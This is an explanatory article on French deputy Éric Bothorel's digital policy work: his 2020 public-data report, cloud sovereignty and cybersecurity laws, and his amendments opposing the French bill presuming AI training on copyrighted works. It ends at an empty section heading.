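# Éric Bothorel on AI regulation in the French National Assembly

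## Bothorel's career and his 2020 report on public data, algorithms and source code

Éric Bothorel has represented the fifth constituency of Côtes-d'Armor, on the north coast of Brittany, in the French National Assembly since June 2017. He belongs to President Emmanuel Macron's camp and specialises in digital policy, including telecoms networks, public data, online platforms and artificial intelligence. In December 2026 Macron proposed him as head of Arcep, the French regulator for telecoms, post and press distribution. The Senate and the Assembly still have to approve the appointment, according to LCP's *Le député Eric Bothorel proposé à la tête de l'Arcep*.

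### Career and offices

Bothorel comes from Paimpol, a port in the constituency, and the Assemblée nationale lists his occupation as senior executive in the private sector. His local office is in Lannion, a town that has depended largely on telecoms research and equipment since the 1960s. After Nokia announced job cuts there in 2020, the state promised €30 million for xG, a project at the research institute b<>com. Bothorel and two local leaders responded jointly in Région Bretagne's *Projet b<>com à Lannion suite au plan social de Nokia* (2020), calling xG a sovereign technology strategy.

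His predecessor, Corinne Erhel, had held the seat since 2007. She died on 5 May 2017 after collapsing during a speech for Macron's presidential campaign. The regulator Arcep called her "one of the leading MPs on telecommunications and digital issues" in its tribute, *Passing of Corinne ERHEL* (2017). Bothorel wrote in his 2022 election leaflet that her values and methods had inspired his work.

He won the 2017 run-off with 66.4% of the vote against a centre-right opponent. In 2022 he beat the candidate of the left-wing party La France insoumise much more narrowly, by 52.5% to 47.5%. In 2024 he kept the seat with 41.2% in a three-way run-off against the left and the far-right Rassemblement National.

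In the Assembly he has served on the committees for economic affairs and European affairs. He was also an ordinary member of the parliamentary office for science and technology, a joint body of deputies and senators, when it adopted its report on AI, *ChatGPT, et après*, in November 2024. The rapporteurs were Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024). Bothorel does not always vote with his group. In November 2020 he was one of ten deputies from Macron's party to oppose a security bill that restricted the filming of police officers.

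### What a deputy can do

Parliamentary committees appoint deputies as rapporteurs to write reports on a bill or a subject. The government can also give a deputy a mission of up to six months, during which he keeps his seat. The recommendations in these reports are not binding. Before his 2020 report, Bothorel had written one on digital taxation with the Socialist deputy Marietta Karamanli in 2018.

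A deputy can also table bills and amendments, as Bothorel has done on AI, and steer a text through the Assembly, as in his work on the cybersecurity bill. An amendment needs a majority to pass, and the Constitution bars deputies from proposing amendments that increase public spending. A French amendment also cannot override an EU regulation.

Questions to ministers are a lighter tool. A deputy can ask them aloud in the chamber or in writing, and ministers are supposed to answer written questions within two months. The answer records the government's position.

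Finally, a deputy can take a matter to an authority, as Bothorel did with his complaints about chatbots and platforms. Any citizen may do this, so a deputy's letter matters more for the publicity it brings than for its legal force. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, handles complaints about personal data. A referral, or *signalement*, goes to a prosecutor, who decides whether to investigate.

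### The EU laws behind his later work

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence and applies directly in France. The original proposal regulated uses of AI according to their risk. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposed strict duties on others, such as software that sorts job applicants. As Sabatou and colleagues recount, the EU's legislators then added rules for the models themselves. A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, like the model behind a chatbot. Article 53 requires its provider to document it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

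The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. Anyone who processes such data needs a legal ground, such as consent, and must keep the data accurate, secure and limited to what the purpose requires. People can ask to see their data, have it corrected and, in some cases, have it erased. Data about health, religion and political opinions has stronger protection. When a company has its European base in another member state, that state's authority normally leads the case, even if the complaint began at the CNIL, the French authority.

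The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and to give reasons when they remove something. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create for society, take measures against those risks and submit to outside audits. The European Commission supervises these platforms on these additional duties.

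### The 2020 report

On 22 June 2020, Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave Bothorel a six-month mission on public data policy. Two officials worked with him: Stéphanie Combes, who ran the Health Data Hub, the state platform for research on health data, and Renaud Vedel, the national coordinator for AI. Both had a professional interest in easier access to data. The mission's report, *Pour une politique publique de la donnée* (Bothorel, Combes and Vedel, 2020), made 37 recommendations.

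The team held more than 200 hearings and collected written comments from over 50 public bodies. Treasury staff abroad surveyed nine countries. An online public consultation ran from 8 October to 9 November 2020 and drew 108 free contributions and 418 comments from 545 registered accounts, a modest turnout for a national exercise. In line with its own principles, the mission released its documents on the state's open data portal (Bothorel, 2020, *Mission politique publique de la donnée*).

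French citizens had been able to request administrative documents since 1978, and in 2016 the Digital Republic Act (*loi pour une République numérique*) required administrations to publish data by default. Bothorel and his colleagues found that most public bodies did not comply. The number of new datasets on the national portal rose from 1,637 in 2014 to 11,085 in 2017, then fell to 4,362 in 2019, though they warned that the fall partly reflects a move to local portals. There was clearer evidence in other figures. Central government departments had not updated 60% of their published datasets for over a year, and nearly 90% of the municipalities and groupings of municipalities covered by the law did not meet their obligations.

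The administration also failed to answer 80% of a sample of 98 requests by the association L'Ouvre-Boîte. That sample is small and comes from campaigners, but official figures also show long delays. Citizens who turned to CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents, waited 176 days on average in 2019. One directorate told the mission that it produced no data because it was not a statistical service. Bothorel and his colleagues concluded that the policy's aim was right but its method had to change.

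#### Code, algorithms and explanations

Much of the report depends on the distinction between an algorithm and its source code. An algorithm is a finite series of steps that leads from given inputs to a result, whether or not a computer carries them out. Source code is the set of instructions that the computer executes. Bothorel and his colleagues compared the algorithm to a recipe and the code to the cooking. Publishing the algorithm helps, but outsiders need the code to check that the administration followed it. Most people can learn little from the code, however. When the public employment service released the code of La Bonne Boîte, a tool for jobseekers, it also made a short video on how the algorithm works.

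Parcoursup, the national platform for admission to higher education, shows how partial such openness can be. The state published only a small share of the platform's code, covering only some of the algorithms that decide where a student goes. The "local algorithms", the criteria by which universities pre-rank applications before a committee looks at them, remained secret. A student union sued the University of the Antilles to obtain them and won in the first court, but lost in June 2019 before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld the law that reserves this information for the applicants concerned, but said that each institution must publish its criteria once admissions are over and state how far it used algorithms.

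CADA held in 2015 that the income tax calculator's source code was an administrative document, and the tax administration released the code in 2016. Researchers at Inria, the national computing institute, used it to formally describe the administration's programming language, which let them derive general properties of the tax calculation. They still needed a special agreement to see all of the code, because the administration withheld part of it on security grounds.

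#### Main recommendations

The 37 recommendations range from civil service training to the requisition of private data in emergencies. The ones that matter most for data, code and algorithms are these:

- **Political leadership (no. 4).** The Prime Minister should take charge of the policy, put it on the agenda of interministerial committees and issue a circular setting out its principles.
- **A chief officer (no. 5).** A full-time official, with a mandate from the Prime Minister, should lead on data, algorithms and source code, with a network of counterparts in the ministries.
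- **Free software (no. 8).** A small office, of three or four people, should help administrations to publish and reuse code.
- **Sanctions (no. 12).** CADA should be able to punish administrations that ignore the rules on access and publication.
- **Security (no. 15).** ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, should advise when openness raises a serious doubt about security.
- **Training data for AI (no. 28).** An experimental "sandbox" should let the CNIL authorise the reuse of personal data to train AI, and their storage for longer than the rules at collection allowed.

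None of the 37 recommendations deals solely with explaining algorithms to the people they affect. The report includes the subject in the chief officer's job description and in a proposed public debate on trust in digital technology (no. 1), but the Parcoursup case suggests that the subject needed its own recommendation.

The mission proposed the sandbox because it worried about dependence on foreign AI. It cited TheraPanacea, a French start-up that uses AI to prepare radiotherapy. The company had backing from the public investment bank in July 2020 but had to negotiate data access with each hospital separately, and did not expect any data before summer 2021. Meanwhile, Chinese competitors were winning contracts with French hospitals, with products trained on data that the mission considered poorer. The example is a good argument for common hospital contracts and faster procedures, but a weaker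 one for exemptions from data protection law, which France could grant only within the limits of the GDPR.

### Objections and answers

Privacy came up most often in the hearings. Bothorel and colleagues answered that personal data should normally be anonymised before publication. Data count as anonymous only if nobody can single out a person in the dataset, link records about the same person across datasets or infer new facts about someone with near certainty, so replacing names with codes is not enough. For data that lose their value when anonymised, they proposed secure access, in which researchers analyse the data on the owner's server without taking a copy.

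The report also argued that French law sometimes goes further than European law requires. The French medicines agency wanted to publish its database of drug side effects but could not, because patients might recognise their own cases. The European Medicines Agency already publishes similar records, and French researchers had turned to American data that they considered worse. The privacy objection looks weak in this case, since the French agency judged the risk to be low and the CNIL recommended changing the law. It is stronger against the sandbox, which would use personal data for a purpose that people did not know about when they provided it.

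IT directors feared that published code would show attackers where the flaws are. Guillaume Poupard, then head of ANSSI, told the mission that secrecy gives a false sense of safety and that finding flaws mostly helps defenders. ANSSI publishes code of its own, but it recommended a risk analysis before any release of data. It gave the example of local authorities that used to post the version numbers of their server software, which helped only attackers.

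The cost objection concerned public bodies that sell data. The navy's hydrographic service earned about €7 million a year this way, 11% of its income. Bothorel and his colleagues considered such income a rent and argued that the wider economy gained more from free data than the seller lost. Their main figure comes from SIRENE, the national register of businesses. Before the register became free in 2017, it brought in about €10 million from some 500 users. It then had 4,400 users, and Bothorel and his colleagues estimated the value released at €88 million. That estimate assumes that every new user values the register at the old price of roughly €20,000, when many presumably came because it was free. The true gain may well be large, but this calculation cannot establish it, and they did call for a proper evaluation in recommendation 3.

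Some of the reluctance to publish had little to do with law or money. One local authority declined to publish its algorithm for allocating nursery places, partly because its elected members would first have had to clarify the criteria. The education ministry worried about crude school rankings, but the mission replied that newspapers already compile these every year. Officials also feared being blamed for untidy code or imperfect figures. The mission recommended training and support from the top, but wrote that it feared its recommendations would go unheeded.

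### From recommendation 4 to the present

Recommendation 4, on leadership by the Prime Minister, was meant to address that fear. The mission had looked at the United Kingdom, which dropped from 4th to 20th place in the OECD's open data index between 2017 and 2019 after the subject slipped off the political agenda. It had also met resistance in France from the head of DINUM, the state's digital directorate, who rejected the idea of a "public data policy" in its own right and preferred to treat data as a tool for other policies.

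Philippe's successor, Jean Castex, received the report on 23 December 2020. The statement from his office, Hôtel de Matignon (2020), was warm but gave a more positive picture than the report. It described shortcomings as occasional and credited France's second place in the OECD ranking to "remarkable" implementation, whereas Bothorel and his colleagues had found no progress in the rankings since 2017. Castex promised a government doctrine early in 2021 and put Amélie de Montchalin, the minister for public transformation, in charge of the follow-up. The free-software association April welcomed the report in *Rapport Bothorel se donner les moyens des ambitions grâce au logiciel libre* (2021) and pressed Castex to act on it.

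Castex took up the subject at an interministerial committee on 5 February 2021. That April he sent ministers a circular that cited Bothorel's report and called for a renewed effort on data, algorithms and source code. Recommendation 4 thus formally became government policy within about four months. The circular also provided for a unit to promote free software, close to what recommendation 8 had sought. But a circular only instructs the administration, so it could not give CADA the power of sanction in recommendation 12, which requires a law.

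In the 2025–26 session, Odap, an observatory of public algorithms, told deputies that the transparency of the systems it had studied was still patchy, according to the minutes of the Assemblée nationale. Odap was referring to information about the systems' source code, budgets, designers, effects and even their existence. Bothorel and his colleagues had raised that last problem in 2020, when they pointed out that citizens can request source code only if they know that the administration has it.

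## Digital sovereignty, the SREN law and France's AI strategy

Bothorel's 2020 report treated dependence on foreign AI mainly as a problem of access to data. Parliament has since taken up other aspects of digital sovereignty, a state's ability to run its essential digital services without depending on foreign suppliers or foreign law. Much of the debate concerns cloud computing, because AI developers and public bodies rent computing power and storage from a few large American companies.

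### What the SREN law changed

The SREN law of 21 May 2024, on securing and regulating the digital space, covers subjects ranging from online pornography to video games, including deepfakes. Anyone who shows the public or a third party a sexual image or recording of a real person, generated by an algorithm without that person's consent, risks up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine. The maximum rises to three years and €75,000 for publication online. Clearly labelling a deepfake avoids the offence unless the content is sexual. The sexual deepfake offence has since come up in the dispute over Grok, the chatbot on X.

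The law also tries to make it easier to change cloud suppliers. Suppliers often attract young companies with free credits, then charge them heavily to move their data elsewhere. The SREN law limits the credits to one year, restricts the transfer fees and requires suppliers to make their services work with competitors' services. Arcep supervises these rules, so Bothorel would be responsible for enforcing them if parliament approves his appointment.

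A third set of rules protects sensitive state data. When a ministry or state agency stores such data with a private cloud company, it must make sure the service protects the data from access by non-European authorities unless EU law permits that access. The main concern is American legislation that can oblige a US company to hand over data even if it stores the data in Europe. The rule covers only data whose exposure could cause serious harm, for instance to public security or health. Projects already under way can obtain an exemption, which ends no later than 18 months after an acceptable alternative becomes available in France.

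Opponents tried to stop the final text on 10 April 2024 with a motion to reject it before debate. Of the 265 deputies who took part, 62% voted against the motion, according to Datan's *Législature 16* (2024), and the Assembly adopted the law the same day. In July 2026, an Assembly inquiry into digital dependence was still calling on the government to publish the law's implementing decrees, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 47* (2026).

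### Bothorel on French digital laws

Missing decrees are one of Bothorel's broader complaints about French digital legislation. He set out his view in June 2026 in the explanation attached to *Amendement n° 12* (Bothorel, 2026), which opposed the presumption bill, a Senate bill on copyright and AI. He wrote that "the announcement is the enemy of the result" and argued that France is late in writing EU rules into national law, yet runs ahead of them elsewhere without caring whether its own laws can work.

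His example was the Marcangeli law of 2023, which set a minimum age of 15 for using social networks without parental consent. Three years later it still had no implementing decrees, and the European Commission had objected that it conflicted with EU law. Deputies then took up a successor, the Miller bill, and by Bothorel's count rewrote its first article four times.

The Marcangeli law supports Bothorel's case well. The SREN law's cloud rules fit it less neatly, because they also anticipated an EU law, the Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025. But the EU had already adopted the Data Act when the deputies voted, so they knew what it contained. Acting early is much riskier when the European text does not yet exist or when the EU has reserved the subject for itself.

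### Health data and American cloud technology

The longest-running French dispute about the cloud concerns the Health Data Hub, the research platform that Bothorel's co-author Stéphanie Combes ran. It chose Microsoft's Azure cloud as its host. In *Appel d'offres pour nouvel hébergeur du HDH*, Philippe Latombe, a centrist deputy who specialises in digital policy, objected that the state had awarded this contract without a tender to a company subject to American law. He also reminded the health minister of a government promise from October 2020, when Cédric O, then in charge of digital affairs, told senators that the government was working on a move to a French or European host.

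Microsoft was still hosting the Health Data Hub three years later. The CNIL approved the arrangement in December 2023, which prompted Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, a deputy of the far-right Rassemblement National, to submit the question *Maintien de Microsoft au sein du Health data hub*. In a separate reply to deputies, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, the government conceded that the main national health database was not on the platform because the platform lacked a sufficiently secure host. Some research projects could use data there temporarily with the CNIL's permission. The government called this unsatisfactory and promised a tender for a secure host.

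To the critics, this outcome confirmed that the original choice of Microsoft was a mistake. Researchers could also cite it, because the argument over the host had become one more obstacle to the data that Bothorel, in his report, wanted to open to them.

The state's main test for a secure host is SecNumCloud, a label that the cybersecurity agency ANSSI grants to cloud services. Suppliers must meet conditions on ownership and on protection from non-European law. They can do so with American technology if a French company controls the service. Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu to offer Microsoft's software in this way, and Thales's subsidiary S3NS does the same with Google's.

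Under this arrangement, a French operator that holds the data and the keys can refuse an American order to disclose them. But it still needs Microsoft or Google for new versions and security updates, and could struggle if Washington forbade them to supply these. Latombe told the inquiry that such a "kill switch" had become a reality, after the American government had Anthropic, the developer of Claude, block access to its latest AI models.

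The inquiry's rapporteur, the Green deputy Cyrielle Chatelain, considered SecNumCloud effective but found that the ministries of justice and culture and the social ministries still used clouds outside the state's own policy. She also said that in the second half of 2025 the American government sent more than 5,500 disclosure requests to Microsoft and more than 60,000 to Google, which complied with 89% of them. These figures show that the American government regularly uses its legal power to request data, but not how many requests concerned French data.

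### Should the state buy French or European?

Lopez-Liguori wants public buyers to be free to prefer European companies. In Souveraine.tech's *La commande publique est un véritable levier pour le développement des entreprises*, he said that the United States favours its own firms through laws such as the Buy American Act, while Europe obeys competition rules that nobody else respects. An amendment from the study group he chaired, co-signed by deputies from Macron's majority, had already passed. It favoured French or European suppliers for the AI in the smart cameras planned for the Paris Olympics.

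The inquiry pursued a similar aim through public procurement instead. Chatelain estimated that public bodies spend €1.5 billion a year on non-European suppliers, and that existing alternatives could replace about €1 billion of this. American companies account for nearly 80% of purchases from the administration's 50 largest software suppliers. The committee therefore proposed reserving a share of public orders for French and European open-source companies by 2030. Anyone may read, change and reuse open-source code, so a customer can in principle switch suppliers without losing the product.

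Vincent Thiébaut, a centre-right deputy on the committee, answered that open source guarantees neither sovereignty nor low costs. He said small firms save on the licence but pay at least €600 a day for maintenance, whereas updates to ordinary business software cost a few hundred euros. Much of that software is already developed in France. Chatelain replied that she wanted to offer small firms an incentive, not to force them. Thiébaut's objection is a good reason to judge products by who controls them and how easily a customer can leave, which depend only partly on open code.

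Bothorel was a member of this committee, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026). The minutes do not list him among the six deputies present on 8 July 2026, when the committee adopted the report, so its proposals cannot simply be attributed to him.

Bothorel and Lopez-Liguori differ most clearly on Europe. Lopez-Liguori would have France find ways around EU competition law, as he says Germany does, while it negotiates changes to that law. Bothorel objects to "national tinkering" where the EU is already writing the rules. He was discussing copyright, but the same reasoning would count against a French purchasing preference that conflicts with EU law, though not against a European preference. Chatelain's committee is closer to Bothorel, since it wants national measures to respect EU law and supports a future "Buy European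 Act".

### The cybersecurity bill

Bothorel's own example of French slowness was the bill for the resilience of critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. He was general rapporteur of the special committee on the bill, responsible for the whole text, while other rapporteurs handled its separate parts. The bill writes into French law the EU's NIS 2 directive, which sets security obligations for important organisations. Unlike the AI Act, a directive needs a national law to take effect, and France's deadline for this one was 17 October 2024.

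According to LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026), the bill would raise the number of organisations with stronger obligations from about 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000, in 18 sectors. ANSSI would gain wider inspection powers, and companies, agencies and local authorities could face penalties for failing to comply.

The Senate passed the bill in spring 2025 and the special committee approved it that September. In June 2026 Bothorel complained that it was still not on the Assembly's agenda. A planned date in early October also fell through. Boero (2026), in *La loi NIS2 encore reportée, nouveau camouflet pour la cybersécurité en France !*, attributed the delay to a disagreement over encryption, although the official explanation was a crowded timetable.

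The disagreement was over Article 16 bis, which senators had added against the government's advice. It was meant to stop anyone from forcing encrypted messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal to weaken their protection. At the time, deputies were debating whether investigators should have "back doors" into these services. Members of parliament told LCP that the intelligence services, led by the domestic service DGSI, had blocked the whole bill because of this article (*Loi sur la cybersécurité*, 2026).

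A compromise ended the blockage. The digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, promised that the government would not bring back any measure to weaken encryption before the end of the parliamentary session, and in return wanted the article removed. Deputies deleted it on 10 November by 69 votes to 37. LCP's *Comment le rejet du budget 2027 pourrait débloquer l'examen d'une loi* (2026) explained that the expected rejection of the budget's revenue section also helped by freeing time in the chamber.

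On 17 November 2026 the Assembly passed the bill at first reading by 464 votes to 64. By then France was more than two years late and facing proceedings before the EU's Court of Justice. Deputies and senators must still agree on a common version before the bill can become law.

Bothorel was right about the delay, but its cause complicates his argument. Article 16 bis, which NIS 2 did not require, held up the European rules for more than a year. The Senate had added the article, and the special committee on which Bothorel was general rapporteur had approved and widened it. It may still have been worth defending, since the promise that replaced it lasts only until the session ends and does not bind later governments.

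### The national AI strategy

France has had a national AI strategy since 2018, when Macron promised €1.5 billion of public money by 2022. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he announced a further €109 billion, mostly private investment in data centres. On 19 November 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu presented a cybersecurity plan that included €200 million for AI (Boero, 2026, *Après le piratage du fisc et des frigos*).

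The Assembly debated the strategy three weeks after the summit. Bernard Benhamou, who heads the think tank Institut de la souveraineté numérique, told deputies that no regulation would hold unless Europe also had an industrial policy and could develop its own technology. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2025) does not list Bothorel among the speakers; Céline Calvez spoke for his group. Senator Corinne Narassiguin had made a similar argument in November 2024 before the parliamentary science office, of which Bothorel was a member. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 198* (2024), she said European regulation was not enough against the size and lead of the United States and China.

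In his June 2026 amendment, Bothorel places more emphasis on the European framework. He presents the AI Act as a standard for trustworthy AI and notes that the EU's AI Office, created in 2024, is meant to promote AI in Europe as well as apply the rules. That answers part of Benhamou's point, but the office cannot supply the capital and computing power that European developers lack.

The inquiry's electricity figures show how hard it is to turn investment in France into French control. The grid operator RTE has reserved 15 gigawatts for data centre projects, equal to 24% of the capacity of France's nuclear plants. European operators account for only 1.4 gigawatts of this, less than a tenth. The large American cloud companies have 2 gigawatts and other non-European operators 2.5, while 9 gigawatts belong to investors who have not said who will use the sites. Chatelain expects most of those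 9 gigawatts to go to the American companies, which can afford them, though this is a guess.

Her committee proposed a moratorium on data centre projects that benefit non-European companies. It also suggested that the state hold a "golden share" in Mistral AI, the French developer of language models, and in the data analysis company ChapsVision. This would let the state veto certain decisions, including some about ownership. It could keep Mistral from coming under American ownership, but it might also deter investors whose money the company needs to compete.

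## The EU AI Act and the dispute over copyright in AI training

Bothorel was already objecting to national rules on AI before the copyright dispute. In March 2025, the Assembly was examining a bill to simplify economic life, and the Senate had added passages on AI to an article about the CNIL's duties. In *Amendement n° CS560*, Bothorel and Travert (2025) proposed deleting them. They called the additions premature because the AI Act already divides supervision among several national authorities and specifies when the data protection authority is responsible. France had until 2 August 2025 to settle the details by law, and the two deputies wanted to wait for that law. They also objected that the Senate had not defined "respectful innovation" in AI. They withdrew the amendment before the debate.

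The argument was fairly easy to make in that case because the AI Act settles much of the question of who supervises AI. EU copyright law leaves more to the member states, particularly who has to prove what in court.

### What EU law allows

Training a language model involves copying huge numbers of texts, which normally requires the rights holders' permission. AI companies rely on the text and data mining exception in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It allows anyone to copy works for automated analysis, even for profit, if they have lawful access to the works and the rights holders have not opted out. For works online, the opt-out should be machine-readable, such as an instruction to web crawlers in a site's robots.txt file.

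The directive is older than ChatGPT, and lawyers disagree about whether the exception covers generative AI. The main doubt, which Maurel (2026) sets out in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, is that exceptions to copyright must be limited to special cases and must not harm the normal exploitation of a work, conditions that are hard to reconcile with copying on this scale. But Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs made under the exception, which suggests that EU legislators thought it applied. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice about a chatbot trained on press articles. In June 2026 Maurel expected a ruling in early 2027.

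The summary of training content under Article 53 should also help rights holders enforce their rights, but it is not a list of works. A novelist who has opted out cannot use it to check whether a company respected her choice or took her book from a pirate library. Maurel cites the American case in which it emerged that Anthropic had used millions of pirated books to train Claude.

### The presumption bill

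The French government tried to get AI companies and rights holders to agree in talks that began in June 2025. The talks failed, according to the Senate's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA*, and senators Laure Darcos, Agnès Evren and Pierre Ouzoulias proposed a law. The Senate passed this presumption bill, also called the Darcos bill, unanimously on 8 April 2026. Szczepanski (2026) predicted in *After the Senate, the Darcos AI Bill Faces Its True Test* that the bill would have a much harder time in the Assembly, given industry pressure and the government's hesitation.

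The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) reproduces the bill's single article. In a civil case, the court must presume that an AI provider used a protected work as soon as a clue "makes this use plausible" (*rend vraisemblable cette utilisation*). The clue can come from the system's development, deployment or output. The provider can defeat the presumption by proving that it did not use the work. The rule would also apply to cases already before the courts.

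Emmanuel Maurel, a left-wing deputy and the bill's rapporteur, defended it in the culture committee on 2 June. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 83* (2026), he argued that the provider should carry the burden of proof because it knows what it trained on, while the author cannot find out. Béatrice Piron, a centre-right deputy who supported him against most of her own group, said that a company would only need to keep a register of its training data. The Conseil d'État, which also advises parliament on bills, had raised no objection concerning the rights of the defence.

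Maurel's wider aim was to push AI companies into buying licences. Such licences hardly exist outside the press, where *Le Monde* has an agreement with OpenAI and Agence France-Presse has one with Mistral. Supporters said they wanted the threat of lawsuits to start negotiations, and Virginie Duby-Muller, a right-wing deputy, reported that some companies were already signing contracts to avoid litigation. Bothorel criticised the method in his plenary amendment, comparing it to the offer nobody can refuse in *The Godfather*.

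He also doubted that France could achieve much on its own. He noted that soon after the law gave press publishers a right to payment from platforms, they had to negotiate with Google again to keep their place in its search results. Maurel replied that Netflix had stayed in France despite obligations to invest in local production, and that most European countries had later copied the French law on fixed book prices. The Netflix example supports his case less than he suggested, because by his own account the EU had also been debating such obligations. The book price law is a better precedent for a country that acts first.

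### The amendments in committee

Bothorel tabled at least eleven amendments for the committee. It rejected eight, and he withdrew a ninth, on works in the public domain, after Maurel said he did not expect Beethoven to sue an AI. The committee then adopted the bill unchanged. Maurel had announced that he would oppose every amendment, because the bill could become law at once only if the Assembly passed the Senate's exact text. The votes are therefore weak evidence about the merits of Bothorel's proposals.

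#### Deleting the article

Bothorel's *Amendement n° AC4* (2026) would have deleted the bill's only article. He took his arguments from the Conseil national des barreaux, the national bar council. It objected that providers would have to prove a negative, which may be impossible with very large datasets, and that this threatened the presumption of innocence. Céline Calvez, a deputy from Bothorel's group who supported the bill, replied that the presumption of innocence applies in criminal law and that the bill covers only civil cases.

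The difficulty of proving that a work was not used is more serious. A company with complete records can search them for a given book, but one that trained a model years ago without keeping them might lose a case even if it never used the book. This could well happen, because the bill covers pending cases.

The bar council also argued that France should have notified the European Commission of the bill, as an EU directive requires for technical rules on online services. If that is right, AI companies could ask French courts not to apply the law. The Conseil d'État considered notification unnecessary.

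#### Exempting providers that comply with the AI Act

Bothorel's *Amendement n° AC9* (2026) contains his clearest argument against over-transposition, which means adding national requirements to those of EU law. It would have exempted any provider that met the transparency obligations in Article 53 from the presumption. He argued that without this exemption, French companies would face more legal uncertainty and the rules would diverge within the single market. He also wrote that the amendment's wording showed how incongruous it was to legislate nationally on a subject the EU already covers.

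Maurel replied that complying with the AI Act does not remove the need for a rule on evidence. He was right about the effect of this amendment, because a provider can publish an adequate summary and still have trained on a pirated novel that the summary does not mention by title. The amendment would have protected that provider from the presumption in a case where the novelist needed it.

Bothorel's broader objection depends on whether the presumption changes copyright itself or only how a breach is proved. The EU has harmonised what counts as copying but leaves much of court procedure to the member states, as the bar council itself acknowledges. The bar council thought that presuming use from a clue changes the substance of the law. The Conseil d'État disagreed and found that the bill left the EU's AI framework intact. Its view is persuasive because the presumption establishes only that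 a provider used a work, and the provider can still argue that the use was legal.

#### Models, clues and opt-outs

Bothorel's *Amendement n° AC1* (2026) would have limited the bill to providers of AI models and left out providers of systems, the products that companies build on those models. A French firm that adds a customer service chatbot to someone else's model has no control over the original training data. Bothorel prepared the amendment with the Fédération française des télécoms, the telecoms industry association, as he stated in the text. Maurel answered that system providers can also adapt a model with new content and profit from it. He added that the Conseil d'État had asked for the reference to systems in order to match the definitions in the AI Act. On this point, Bothorel's amendment would have departed from the European wording.

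He was on firmer ground when he called the trigger vague. In place of a single clue, Bothorel's *Amendement n° AC6* (2026) required three things together:

- a similarity between the work and the training data that the provider had declared or that could be identified;
- the system's ability to reproduce characteristic elements of the work;
- the absence of documents from the provider showing that it had excluded the work from training.

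Jean Bodart, whose centrist group supported the bill, also worried about vagueness. He pointed out that a model can pick up an author's style without training on the author's books, so imitating a style should not be enough. But Bothorel's first condition would require authors to compare their work with data that they usually cannot see. Maurel had objected to a milder amendment by Prisca Thevenot, also from Bothorel's group, because it made creators prove what the bill was supposed to help them prove, and that objection applies even more to AC6.

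Bothorel's *Amendement n° AC8* (2026) would have reserved the presumption for rights holders who had already opted out. He found it incoherent to help people who had not used the remedy that EU law gives them. There is some logic in this. The EU exception for text and data mining lets a company with lawful access mine a work if its owner has not objected, so the owner could not win a case by proving use alone. But the amendment overlooked the requirement of lawful access, which a company that took a book from a pirate library would not meet, whether or not the author had opted out.

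### The Munich judgment and amendment 24

After losing in committee, Bothorel tabled an alternative for the full Assembly on 4 June. His *Amendement n° 24* (2026) would have replaced the presumption with one sentence in the intellectual property code, saying that memorisation in generative language models "may be considered a reproduction". A model memorises a text when it stores the text in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and can reproduce it.

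He based this on a Munich Regional Court judgment of 11 November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, had sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT gave out protected song lyrics almost unchanged in response to simple requests. The chatbot had not looked the lyrics up online. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the data as a whole. It also argued that users were responsible for the answers because they had written the requests, and it relied on the text and data mining exception.

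The court compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics, because texts so long and complex could not match by coincidence. EU law protects against reproduction in any form, so it did not matter that the model held the lyrics as probability values. The court accepted that the mining exception covers the copies a company makes while assembling and preparing training data, because those copies serve only for analysis and do not compete with the work. It refused to extend the exception to a lasting copy inside the model, and it treated the lyrics in the answers as a separate infringement. It held OpenAI responsible for both infringements and largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages.

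In June 2026 Bothorel described the judgment as not yet final. As a German decision of first instance, it does not bind French courts, though they may find its reasoning useful because they apply the same EU rules. Bothorel also cited the judgment in AC1 to support making only model providers responsible. It is weak support, because OpenAI supplied both the model and the chatbot, so the court did not have to consider a firm that had built on someone else's model.

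Bothorel considered the sentence in amendment 24 superfluous, but thought it would guide judges and lawyers. It is hard to reconcile with his opposition to national rules, because it would put into French law an interpretation of a right that the EU has harmonised. If the Court of Justice takes a different view of memorisation in the Hungarian case, French courts will have to follow its ruling. The ruling is less likely to affect the presumption, because the presumption concerns evidence.

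### Who must prove what

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a copyrighted French song, the chatbot reproduces them in full, and the songwriter sues the chatbot's provider. In every version, she must first show that she holds the rights.

| | What the songwriter must prove | What the company can answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing law** | The model or its answer copied the song | It did not copy the song, or an exception allowed the copy |
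| **Presumption bill** | One clue makes use of the song plausible; the recital would very probably be enough | It must prove that it did not use the song, or show that the use was legal |
| **Amendment 24** | The model memorised the song; the recital is strong evidence | The words came from elsewhere, such as a web search, or this memorisation is not a reproduction |

The bill would not change much for this songwriter, who already has good evidence. It would matter far more to a novelist whose book helped train a model that never quotes it. She cannot show that the model memorised her book, so amendment 24 would not help her. Under the bill, she could produce evidence that the company had downloaded a pirate library containing her novel, and the company would then have to prove it had not used the book. The amendment and the bill deal with different problems, and a law could include both,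 although Bothorel presented the amendment as an alternative to the bill.

### Is every work presumed copied?

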